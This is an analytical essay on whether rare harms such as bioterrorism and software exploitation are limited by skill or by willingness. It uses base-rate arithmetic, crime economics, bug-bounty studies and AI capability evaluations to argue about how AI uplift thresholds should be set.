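# Is a rare harm rare because it is hard, or because few people try? Base rates, incentives and AI capability thresholds

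## Two explanations for a rare harm, and why AI safety depends on which is right

Biological attacks are very rare, although many people are trained in biology. *Biological and biomedical sciences research doctorate recipients*, a table from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), lists 9,797 new American doctorates in the field for 2024. The yearly counts in NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex* add up to about 97,500 for 2014 to 2024. Only one bioterrorist attack has killed anyone since the 1980s, according to Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay based on interviews with biosecurity professionals. That attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people in the United States.

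Most of these doctorates have little to do with dangerous microbes, since the total includes fields such as ecology and neuroscience. But 1,092 of the 2024 graduates took their degree in microbiology and immunology, and there has been only one fatal attack in about four decades.

Software has a similar gap between what people could do and what they do. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and each one listed in a public catalogue has an identifier called a CVE. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4 per cent of the CVEs published in the same months, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. The figure may understate the eventual total because, as Garrity points out, attackers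 often get to a flaw months or years after its publication. Even so, there is no evidence of attacks on the great majority of known flaws.

Because biological attacks are rare, they are harder to learn from than cyberattacks, which are common even though any particular flaw is rarely exploited. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few cases, she adds, it is hard to say whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

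### Few can, or few try

One explanation is that few people can cause the harm. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, practical skill, equipment and time, and most people who would like to use one lack some of these. Olvera reports that practitioners find such weapons difficult to make, but two experts she consulted gave widely different estimates of how many people in the United States could do it, from under a hundred to tens of thousands.

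The other explanation is that many people could cause the harm but hardly any of them try. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer was that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and are busy with other things. Batalis makes the same point about trained biologists, whose skill does not imply any wish to use it for harm. Some skilled people may be exceptions. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Such use is far from proof that any of them meant to attack anyone.

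Specialists disagree about how much skill biological misuse requires. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest path requires only foundational laboratory skills, and warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a protection. But if the work is easier than most people suppose, more people could already have done it, and something other than skill must explain why they have not. Given the same historical record, a lower estimate of the difficulty therefore goes with a lower estimate of how many people are willing.

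There is also a mixed case, in which people do not try because they expect to fail. Someone with a grievance considers a biological attack, decides it would almost certainly fail, and either gives up or picks another method. The expected difficulty deterred this person, but an observer who counts attempts finds none and may conclude that nobody was interested. Olvera similarly describes would-be attackers as weighing drawbacks against benefits and choosing the tool most likely to achieve their goal.

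The mixed case matters because extra skill would make each attempt more likely to succeed and would also prompt attempts that people now think hopeless. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) allow for an effect of this kind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, when they write that a greater potential for destruction increases the incentive to attack. The number of attempts would also depend on what people believe about AI, as well as on its real abilities. People could try and fail with a model that only seemed helpful, and might not try at all with a truly helpful one that had a reputation for refusing.

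### Terms

The *base rate* of a harm is how often that kind of event has happened, either per year or per person able to cause it. Fatal bioterrorism has happened once in about forty years, but its rate per able person is unknown because nobody agrees on how many people are able to carry it out. The *latent supply* is the group of people who could already cause the harm but do not, because of law, norms or incentives. It is small if few people can cause the harm, and large if many can but few try.

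*Uplift* is the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what they could do without it. The *baseline* is the level of ability, or of harm, without the system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal advantage that a "determined user" gets from a model, compared with the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Because this definition assumes a user who has already decided to act, measuring uplift this way doesn't show how many such people exist.

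A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Developers try to set thresholds where the danger would rise sharply. Where that happens depends on the *binding constraint*, the factor whose loosening would most increase the number of harmful events. Skill is not the binding constraint on arson, because almost any adult can set fire to a building and lessons in lighting fires would add few arsons. Counterfeiting banknotes takes craft and equipment, and a cheap machine that supplied both would probably add a good many counterfeiters, so skill is the binding constraint in this example.

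### What a threshold about novices takes for granted

AI systems now supply a good deal of skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run without human help. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) that models from mid-2025 often gave beginners wrong advice about biology lab work and that 2026 models are more accurate. In AISI's tests, models still struggled to carry a DNA-design task through from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

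Developers watch for the point at which such help becomes dangerous, and they often define it by what a novice could do with the model. According to Transformer, OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was close to giving novices the ability to cause severe harm with biology. The reasoning behind such a threshold is that novices cannot make a biological weapon, so a model that teaches them how increases the number of people who can, and this leads to more attacks.

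The last step holds only if some of the new members want to attack and nothing else stops them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes a million novices able to carry out an attack. If one in 100,000 of them would go ahead, the model has created ten attackers, but if only one in 100 million would, the expected number is 0.01. An experiment that measured only how well novices performed with the model's help would give the same result in both cases. Treating that result as a direct measure of danger assumes that lack of skill is what limits the number of attacks.

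*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a related argument about cyberattacks. A tool that lowers the technical barrier can let less sophisticated people attack, which may make attacks much more frequent, but the effect depends on who adopts the tool and how often they use it. The paper concludes that language models may change the threat from deceptive messages less than tests of their ability alone would suggest. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, likewise stresses the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

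Developers still have a serious reason to worry about novices. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that "malicious (but otherwise average) people", of whom there may be many, will be able to use the intelligence of powerful AI. If so, the good behaviour of biologists is weak evidence about what everyone else would do. Years of training certainly give biologists careers to lose, and may also filter out people who want to kill strangers. An AI system that made the training unnecessary would remove any such filter as well as the technical difficulty.

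Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer nonetheless worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. With AI's help, a disgruntled postdoctoral virologist is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same intent. Amodei partly shares this concern, as he expects people who already have expertise could do more damage than before. A developer who tests AI only with beginners would miss the added risk from experts.

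### Restraints other than skill

If many people can cause a harm but few try, something must hold them back. There are at least four possible reasons, and AI could affect each differently.

Law is the most visible deterrent. Shah and colleagues observe that police and intelligence services prevent severe harm partly by making it impossible, as when they intercept an attack, and partly by making it undesirable, because the threat of prison puts most people off. Both effects depend on detection. Shah and colleagues also warn that AI could help attackers evade surveillance, which would lower the risk of capture, though it could also help the people who watch for them. If that risk fell, people who already had the necessary skill could start to attack.

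Moral norms restrain people who would refuse to cause harm even if they were certain to escape punishment. These norms are hard to study because a refusal usually leaves no trace, and observers can't tell a person who holds back out of conscience from one who fears prison. But the two would respond differently to a tool that made detection less likely. The number of people without such scruples can also change. Olvera raises the possibility that large economic shifts could leave more people disgruntled and interested in biological weapons.

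The reward also matters, and for biological weapons it is often poor. Olvera explains that an attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and cannot easily protect friends from it without revealing the plan. *Going Viral*, an article on the lessons of COVID-19 for bioterrorism, suggests that the pandemic might attract apocalyptic cults and some extremist groups to such weapons but is more likely to discourage most other terrorists. Reward also helps explain why attackers ignore so many software flaws. A flaw in a program that few people use is worth little to a criminal, however skilled. About a third of the newly exploited vulnerabilities in Garrity's count were in content management systems, the widely used software behind many websites.

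Finally, an attacker may have an easier way to reach the same end. This restraint is separate from poor reward, since even a fairly effective weapon will go unused if an easier one would achieve the same result. Olvera argues that for almost any real objective, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is quicker to prepare and more predictable than a pathogen. AI can help plan those attacks too. If it makes every method easier by a similar amount, attackers may still rank the methods in the same order, and biological attacks could remain rare while other kinds became more common.

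## Theory: what a low rate of harm can and cannot tell us

The number of times a harm happens in a year is the product of four quantities:

events per year = people × share able × share of those who try × share of attempts that succeed

The share who try is the share of able people who make an attempt in a given year. It represents willingness, whatever the others' reasons for not trying. The same approach can include more factors. For example, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model with six.

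Researchers can count people fairly well, and they can count events if the harm is as visible as a fatal attack. They seldom know the three shares. One equation cannot determine three unknowns, so many combinations of shares fit the same base rate.

### Two worlds with one event a year

Two hypothetical worlds each have 100 million people, and we assume for now that every attempt to cause the harm succeeds. In world A, 1 person in 100,000 (1,000 people) can cause the harm, and 1 in 1,000 of them tries each year. In world B, 1 person in 10 (10 million people) can cause it, and 1 in 10 million of them tries each year. Both worlds have one event a year, so someone who saw only the yearly count could not tell which world they lived in.

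If an AI system makes everyone able to cause the harm, and the newly able people are as willing as those who were able before, world A will have 100,000 events a year and world B will have 10.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Able people | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Share of able people who try each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Events a year now | 1 | 1 |
| Events a year if everyone is able | 100,000 | 10 |
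| Headroom in ability | 100,000 | 10 |
| Headroom in willingness | 1,000 | 10 million |

A factor's *headroom* is how many times larger it could become. No share can exceed one, so ability could grow 100,000-fold in world A but only tenfold in world B. In both worlds, the headroom in ability multiplied by the headroom in willingness is 100 million, the number of people divided by the number of events. The base rate therefore fixes the total headroom but provides no information about how it divides between ability and willingness.

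A small amount of uplift would not show which world we are in either. If AI doubled the number of able people, both worlds would go from one event to two, and a fivefold increase would give five events in both. The worlds differ only after the number of able people has grown tenfold, when everyone in world B is already able. A developer who saw harm rise in proportion to early uplift might wrongly expect it to keep rising.

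The effect also depends on who gets the uplift. If an AI system reached a random 1 per cent of the population, it would make about a million more people able in world A, and the count would rise to about 1,000 events a year. In world B, a tenth of that million were already able, and the count would rise only from 1 to 1.09.

Headroom is the most a factor could grow, and a factor with a lot of headroom need not be the binding constraint. In world B, willingness could in principle grow ten-million-fold, but it is hard to imagine anything that would turn every able person into an attacker.

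### Who the newly able people are

The example assumed that ability and willingness are unrelated. If they are related, the base rate is a poor guide to what everyone else would do with the same ability, because it reflects only the people who could already act.

Skilled people may be less willing than others to kill. As the previous section noted, long training gives people careers to lose and may filter out some who want to kill. Suppose that in world B the 90 million people who lack the skill are 100 times as willing as the 10 million who have it. Giving everyone the skill would then produce about 900 events a year, instead of the 10 from the simple calculation.

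The relation can also run the other way, because people who badly want to cause a harm may learn how. The able group would then already include many of the most determined people, and those outside it would be less willing on average. If the unskilled people in world A were a thousandth as willing as the skilled ones, making everyone able would lead to about 100 events a year instead of 100,000. With both changes, world B would be more dangerous than world A.

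Failed attempts can help show whether a harm is rare because it is hard or because few people try. An unskilled person who tries and fails isn't counted among successful attacks, but may well appear in police records. Many such failures would suggest that some unskilled people are willing to attack. A lack of them is harder to interpret, since willing but unskilled people may not try because they expect to fail.

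Treating ability as something a person either has or lacks is also crude. *Who Should We Fear More* models biological risk as a chain of steps and gives each actor a level of power that affects the chance of completing each one. Powerful actors are rare in the model and weak ones are common, but when the chain is long, the culprit is still likely to be a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

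Suppose a strong actor completes each step of a task 99 per cent of the time, a weak actor completes each step 50 per cent of the time, and there are 500 weak actors for every strong one. If the task has ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and the 500 weak actors together average about half a success. If it has three steps, the weak actors average about 62 successes and the strong actor about one. An AI system that removed steps from a task would therefore change who was likely to cause harm, as well as raise the number of events.

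### Why an able person might not try

Willingness can also change. The standard economic account, Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In Becker's view, some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because they have different basic motives.

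Becker writes the expected value of an offence as *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*), where *Y* is the income from the offence, *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction. For a person who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*, the gain minus the average punishment.

Suppose an offence brings in $10,000 and carries a 10 per cent chance of a punishment as bad as losing $50,000, so that it is worth $5,000 on average. Someone who could earn $3,000 from honest work in the same time does better by offending, but someone equally able to commit the offence who could earn $8,000 does not. Becker adds that people who could earn more outside prison generally lose more from a sentence of a given length. This is one reason to expect skilled people to be less willing to offend, at least if their skills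 also pay well in legal work.

The example also shows how willingness to offend depends on the expected chance of success. If the same offence succeeded half the time, the average punishment would cancel out its average gain of $5,000, and nobody with any paid alternative would try. If success were certain, the offence would be worthwhile for everyone who earns less than $5,000 honestly. Doubling the success rate could therefore raise the number of attempts from almost none to a great many.

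Becker notes a widespread view that offenders respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally equal increase in punishment, and cites early studies of seven American felonies that usually found this pattern. If this pattern holds generally, an AI system that lowered the chance of conviction would add more offences than a proportionally equal cut in sentences would. Better legal options would reduce offences. MacLeod and Rivera (2024), in *Positive Incentives*, point to growing evidence that income support and employment subsidies can reduce crime.

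Becker's *Y* includes psychological rewards as well as money, so the formula can also cover an ideological terrorist. But nobody can observe what such an attacker expects to gain, and a person who plans to die may care little about prison. For these people, the model can suggest whether willingness would rise or fall, but it helps little in estimating by how much.

Attackers can also switch between methods. Suppose 50 people use a method worth $5,000 to each of them, and another method is worth $4,000. If an AI system raises the second method's value to $4,900, none of them has reason to switch. If it raises the value to $5,100, all 50 may switch. If they do, use of the second method rises from 0 to 50 while the total number of attacks stays the same. Any increase in harm then depends on how much more damage the second method does, which could be a great deal if attackers moved from guns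 to pathogens.

### Why most insecure people escape attack

Online crime shows that a harm can be technically easy to cause and still miss most of its possible victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) asked why most internet users came to no harm each year despite weak passwords and unpatched software. Estimates at the time suggested that criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5 per cent of users annually.

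They answer that an attack made for money has to be profitable on average. The attacker can find out who is careless only by trying everyone, so the gains from a few careless people must cover the cost of all the failures.

Florêncio and Herley work this out for people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1 per cent of users do so, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of users and the bank username for 1 per cent. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If the account holds $100 and 100 attackers try the same attack, each can expect $1. Searching for the names of a million people's dogs would surely cost more than that.

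The people with weak passwords are safe in this example because there are too few of them to make the attack worthwhile. If the cost of trying the attack on a million people fell to 50 cents, it would become profitable, and everyone with a weak password would be exposed at about the same time. No one could have predicted this from a long period without attacks.

Choosing targets more carefully is difficult when good ones are rare. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed when only 1 person in 10,000 is a worthwhile target. The attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. To discover such a sign, the attacker would first need many known victims.

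A thief who breaks into a bank account may still earn nothing, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore often need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on irreversibly. Herley describes recruiting mules as the limiting factor in the business of stealing bank passwords. If so, an AI system that made password theft ten times easier would add little fraud unless it also helped recruit mules.

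Criminals may also ignore a working attack because they have an easier one. Florêncio and Herley cite a published method for defeating the PIN check on European payment cards. Thieves had little reason to use it, since shops in Europe also accepted American cards that lacked this protection.

All of this applies to strangers who attack in bulk for money. Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers motivated by revenge, fame or curiosity, and those who want one particular victim. A government after a specific secret will accept costs that would ruin a criminal business, and a terrorist might too, so a low rate of attacks by them needs another explanation.

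### What an attack must earn

Language models make the cost side of this calculation especially important. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), an attack is profitable only if the profit per victim times the number of victims exceeds the cost of finding a vulnerability and building an exploit, a working way to use it.

Suppose an attacker makes 25 cents per victim. An attack that costs $1,000 to prepare needs 4,000 victims to break even, in line with the paper's estimate of at least several thousand users. A program with 10 million users could yield up to $2.5 million, which would easily cover $100,000 of preparation. A program with 10,000 users would yield at most $2,500, but it would still be a good target if preparation cost a thousandth as much, or $100. Carlini and colleagues argue that the cost doesn't fall nearly that far,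 because an attacker has to understand a program before finding its flaws, however few people use it.

If preparation for the small program costs $5,000, the attacker loses $2,500. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the attacker makes $2,000. The paper assumes a technically capable criminal group, so in this example AI makes an attack profitable that the group could already carry out.

Carlini and colleagues tried a version of this with 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. They ran the code through Claude 3.7 Sonnet for $270. The model flagged 54 extensions as possibly vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of them high-severity. That is $90 for each serious flaw. An attacker would have to make more than 9 cents per user to cover the cost of the model, before paying anyone to check the reports and build the exploits. The researchers concluded that such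 attacks were probably not yet profitable, but could become so as models got cheaper.

A year later, much stronger models could search far better-defended software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand runs of an Anthropic model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

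Like the thief guessing dogs' names, an attacker also has to pay for the failures. At 25 cents per victim, an attacker would need 200 victims to recover $50 and 80,000 to recover $20,000. If the $20,000 produced 40 useful findings, each would cost $500, which would take 2,000 victims to recover. These sums cover only the search, and many flaws would earn an attacker nothing.

The original formula also fits less well when attempts take little effort, because it counts people and assumes that each makes at most one attempt a year. lucavauda's blog post *Failure got cheap* argues that the number of attempts an attacker can make now matters more than the choice of target. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The post points out that real attempts are often not independent, because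 an AI agent can learn from earlier failures. But repeated attempts don't help if the attack requires a step that the attacker cannot do at all.

### How little a short record can rule out

The base rate of a rare harm is itself uncertain. If events happen independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* years without an event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*n* a year.

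Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk of death above 1 in 100.

Similarly, forty years without an attack would be consistent with a rate of 0.075 a year, or about one attack every 13 years. A single event in forty years, like the one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, still leaves the rate uncertain, with the usual 95 per cent interval running from about one event in 1,600 years to one in 7.

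The uncertainty is greater for AI developers because they need the rate per able person, and a record without attacks is reassuring about that rate only if many people were able to attack. Suppose that neither world A nor world B had seen an attack in forty years. World A, with 1,000 able people, would have 40,000 person-years of experience, and the upper limit on the rate would be about 1 attack per 13,000 able people each year. World B, with 10 million able people, would have 400 million person-years and a limit of about 1 per 133 million. If AI then made everyone equally able and willingness stayed the same, these limits would allow up to 7,500 attacks a year in world A but fewer than one in world B.

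Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that people have also misused the rule by treating 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. If the true rate were 3/*n*, the next *n* years would bring three events on average, and more than three about 35 per cent of the time.

Another mistake is to replace every unknown in the formula with an upper limit and multiply the limits together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that this compounds the pessimism. If two independent quantities each have a 5 per cent chance of exceeding their limits, the chance that both do is only 1 in 400. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid rather than conservative, by using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. For a rare attack, the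 available information would include failed plots, the difficulty of the task and what similar people do when they have the chance.

More years of data would help only if conditions stayed the same. lucavauda argues that past rates of cyberattack lose much of their value when AI capability jumps within a year. This is a fair worry for any harm that was rare because few people had the skill to cause it. If a harm was rare mainly because few people wanted to cause it, and AI hasn't changed that, past rates should remain a better guide.

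### Two informative tests

Because the count alone cannot separate ability from willingness, the most useful evidence comes from cases where one changed and the other stayed roughly the same.

One test is to change the reward and hold skill fixed. Suppose a new reward makes 1 in 100 able people try. World A, which has only 1,000 able people, would have 10 events a year, while world B would have 100,000 events. A large rise soon after the reward changes is evidence that there were already many able people who had not been trying. If the number of events barely rises, few people may be able, or they may not care about the reward. Timing matters because a high reward that lasts for years will also lead people to acquire the skill.

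The other test is to change skill and hold the reward fixed, as when a new tool makes an old crime easier without making it pay more. If the crime then rises, lack of skill was probably holding it back. In *The Sutton effect*, a report from the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas found that "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software from plain-language instructions, had so far changed the business of cybercrime little. This fits the view that coding skill was not what limited cybercrime. But they also observe that criminals had long automated much of the low-level work, so the new tools may have given them little new skill.

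## Bug bounties and exploit markets: does higher pay bring out more flaws?

A bug bounty is a payment a software company makes to an outsider who reports a vulnerability. Raising the bounty increases the reward without changing anyone's skill, so a quick rise in reports of serious flaws would suggest that people already had the skill to find them.

### Where a flaw can go

Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the software's owner, who may pay a bounty and will normally fix the problem. The finder can also sell it to a broker. Brokers resell flaws and exploits to governments or other clients, sometimes through a chain of other brokers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*. The third option is to use the flaw for crime or sell it to someone who will.

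*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than software owners do, but only for a narrow selection of flaws. Brokers don't want a typical flaw in a company's website, so whoever finds one gives up little by reporting it. But someone who reports a way to take over any iPhone unnoticed may be turning down millions of dollars.

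How much criminals would pay also depends on the flaw. Sridhar and Ng (2021) make this point in *Hacking for good*, drawing on an interview with Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer. A flaw in a social network mostly yields stolen logins, which sell for little on the black market, so the network can easily outbid criminals for it. A flaw in a bank's systems is easier to turn into money. Criminals can also get some exploits for free, because security researchers often publish working demonstrations (*Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits*).

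Using some of these outlets carries legal risk. Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. A court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero*. In the same week of February 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the broker and its owner. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) describes these as the first sanctions under a law against the theft of American intellectual property.

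But the law can also deter honest finders from reporting flaws, because a company may sue a person who probes its systems uninvited. Some companies publish a disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw without being sued. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, that 93 per cent of the companies in the Forbes Global 2000 had no such policy. HackerOne also surveyed 1,698 of its top researchers, and nearly a quarter had not reported a flaw they found because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability.

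These researchers are a visible part of the latent supply. They had the skill and had already found the flaw, but fear of a lawsuit stopped them from reporting it. A larger bounty might have tempted some of them, but a promise not to sue would have addressed that fear directly. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) recommends legal protection for security researchers as one way to strengthen America's own supply of exploits.

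Conscience is harder to observe, because a researcher who reports a flaw to a bank for $500 may be acting on principle or may not know any criminals who would buy it. HackerOne's researchers have a reputation as ethical hackers who would never turn to crime, though Stamos suspects that some of them consider what a flaw would sell for elsewhere.

### A small response for ordinary flaws

Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of how strongly bug bounty hunters respond to money, by testing whether a programme got more valid reports when it paid more per report. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 observations, each covering one programme in one month. Together, the programmes had received over 50,000 valid reports.

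Companies that pay well differ from the rest in other ways, so a simple comparison would mislead. They may be richer or more famous, and a researcher may want the credit for breaking into a famous company. Sridhar and Ng therefore adjusted for revenue, industry, the programme's age and its number of Twitter followers, a measure of fame. They also adjusted for how quickly the company dealt with reports and how many new programmes had joined HackerOne that month.

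The last two adjustments were for a company's speed and the number of new programmes, but reports could themselves affect both. A large number of reports slows a company's security team, and successful reporting across HackerOne may persuade more companies to join. Sridhar and Ng therefore replaced each measure with one that the current month's reports could not have affected. For speed, they used the company's speed three months earlier. For new programmes, they used the number of data breaches publicly reported in the previous nine months, reasoning that frightening news leads companies to sign up. In another version, they compared each programme only with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies.

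They found an *elasticity of supply* of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. This is the percentage rise in the number of valid reports when the bounty rises by 1 per cent. With a constant elasticity *e*, doubling the bounty multiplies the number of reports by 2^*e*, an increase of roughly 7 to 15 per cent. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its bounty would bring about one extra report every two to four months. If the same elasticity held for much larger changes, a company that wanted twice as many reports would have to raise its bounty to at least 32 times the original amount.

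The true elasticity is probably somewhat larger, as Sridhar and Ng accept, because they had no stand-in for the bounty itself and no measure of how serious each flaw was. Serious flaws earn more and usually take longer to find. A month in which researchers concentrated on them could combine high average payments with few reports, which would lower the model's estimate of the effect of pay. HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes, funded the work, employed Ng and had formerly employed Sridhar. A finding that small companies can manage with modest bounties suits its business.

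Even if the low elasticity estimate is correct, it has two possible explanations. Sridhar and Ng's explanation is that researchers care mainly about things other than money, such as experience, reputation or helping others. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers may already be finding nearly as many of the easy flaws as they can, so higher pay would bring out few more.

### A large response at the top

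In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had hardly changed since 2013. The highest payment for a flaw in its most sensitive services, which it calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while payments for the least important services stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, all Google employees, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They studied 957 separate vulnerabilities reported by 487 researchers. As a check, they used two other Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed.

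The monthly number of vulnerabilities rose from roughly 37 to 50 in the main programme, and from about 15 to 16.5 in the two other programmes. Because the average payment in the main programme rose by around 170 per cent, Wang and colleagues calculated an elasticity of only 0.21, close to the top of Sridhar and Ng's range.

In Tier 0, by contrast, researchers went from reporting about one flaw every three months to more than three a month, and the average payment per flaw rose from $7,417 to $16,626. Wang and colleagues divide the 900 per cent rise in reports by the 124 per cent rise in pay to get an elasticity of 7.24.

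That figure is uncertain because it rests on about six flaws before the change and 20 after it. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2.2 to 32. When changes are this large, the estimate also depends on the method. The constant-elasticity formula used above for HackerOne would give an elasticity of about 2.9 for the same tenfold rise in reports, and about 0.3 for all flaws together. By either method, supply at the top responded far more than supply overall.

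The elasticity was also above 1 for reports that Google's reviewers marked as having exceptional merit, but it was only about a quarter for flaws they rated high or critical in severity. A flaw's tier depends on which service it is in, while its severity depends on what an attacker could do with it. Google had tied the largest increases to the most sensitive services, so researchers seem to have focused on those services rather than finding more dangerous flaws of every kind.

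The timing also makes the result harder to interpret. Google announced a separate bounty programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity alone may have attracted researchers. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws, about 40 per cent of the earlier total, the overall rise disappeared, but the rises in Tier 0 and high-merit reports remained.

### Who found the extra flaws

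Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had taken part before July 2024, from newcomers. Veterans accounted for much of the increase in high-value flaws, although they reported fewer flaws overall than before. They apparently shifted their effort from ordinary flaws to valuable ones. Newcomers reported enough flaws to offset the veterans' decline and raise the overall total.

The number of new researchers changed little in the first months after rewards rose, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that veterans may always have been able to find Tier 0 flaws and now found it worth the effort. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes.

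The veterans' results closely fit the idea of latent supply. Within six months, people who had been looking at Google's software for years found several times as many flaws of the most valuable kind. They are unlikely to have become several times more skilled in that time, so lack of skill does not explain the earlier rate of one every three months.

However, three flaws a month is a small number for one of the world's largest software companies, and the monthly count of Tier 0 and high-merit flaws declined later in 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining flaws may have become harder to find after researchers had reported so many. If so, part of the early rise came from using up a limited stock, and the same payment would bring fewer flaws each year afterwards.

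### Why the two studies differ

The two studies agree fairly well about reports as a whole and differ only over the most valuable ones, which Sridhar and Ng could not identify separately. The median bounty in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367. Someone who comes across a small flaw while using a website may spend an evening writing it up for that sum, but doubling the payment will not make them come across more flaws. Wang and colleagues call such people incidental researchers, in contrast to professionals, who treat the work as a major source of income and choose their targets accordingly.

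HackerOne's managers described the same division to Sridhar and Ng. They said that newcomers eager for exposure cared little about price, while the best researchers had many options and cared more. Ability is also very unevenly spread. Sridhar and Ng cite an earlier finding that the top 7 per cent of researchers submitted nearly 40 per cent of the valid reports.

The studies also look at different kinds of variation in pay. Sridhar and Ng looked at ordinary variation across many programmes over five years, and researchers may never have noticed much of it. Google made one large, public increase after a decade of almost no change. The size of that increase probably helped, because a professional will not drop a familiar target for an extra 10 per cent.

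A company that raises its bounties can also draw skilled researchers away from other companies' software, so its own count of reported flaws may go up without the total going up. Wang and colleagues found almost no movement between Google's own programmes, but they could not see who had arrived from elsewhere. If every company had tripled its top bounty at once, each would probably have gained less than Google did.

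### Legal pay is not criminal gain

Neither study measured how many people would commit a crime for more money. A researcher who accepts $100,000 from Google gives up only time, and gains a public success that may lead to a better job. If a criminal gang offered the same sum, the researcher would also have to weigh prison, conscience and the chance that the gang never pays. Many people who are strongly drawn to Google's offer would refuse the gang's at any price. People who already live by crime don't appear in Google's data.

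The motives behind the low elasticity may not carry over to criminals either. Sridhar and Ng note that researchers want publicity partly because it can bring consulting work and job offers. Criminals have reputations among themselves, but a crime is unlikely to help them get legitimate work. People who report flaws mostly for recognition therefore tell us little about those who would exploit them.

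Finding a flaw is also only the first step in an attack. An attacker still has to build a reliable exploit, use it without getting caught and make money from it. The last step can be the hardest, as it is for people who steal bank passwords. Even if higher criminal rewards led people to find many more flaws, the number of attacks might rise by much less.

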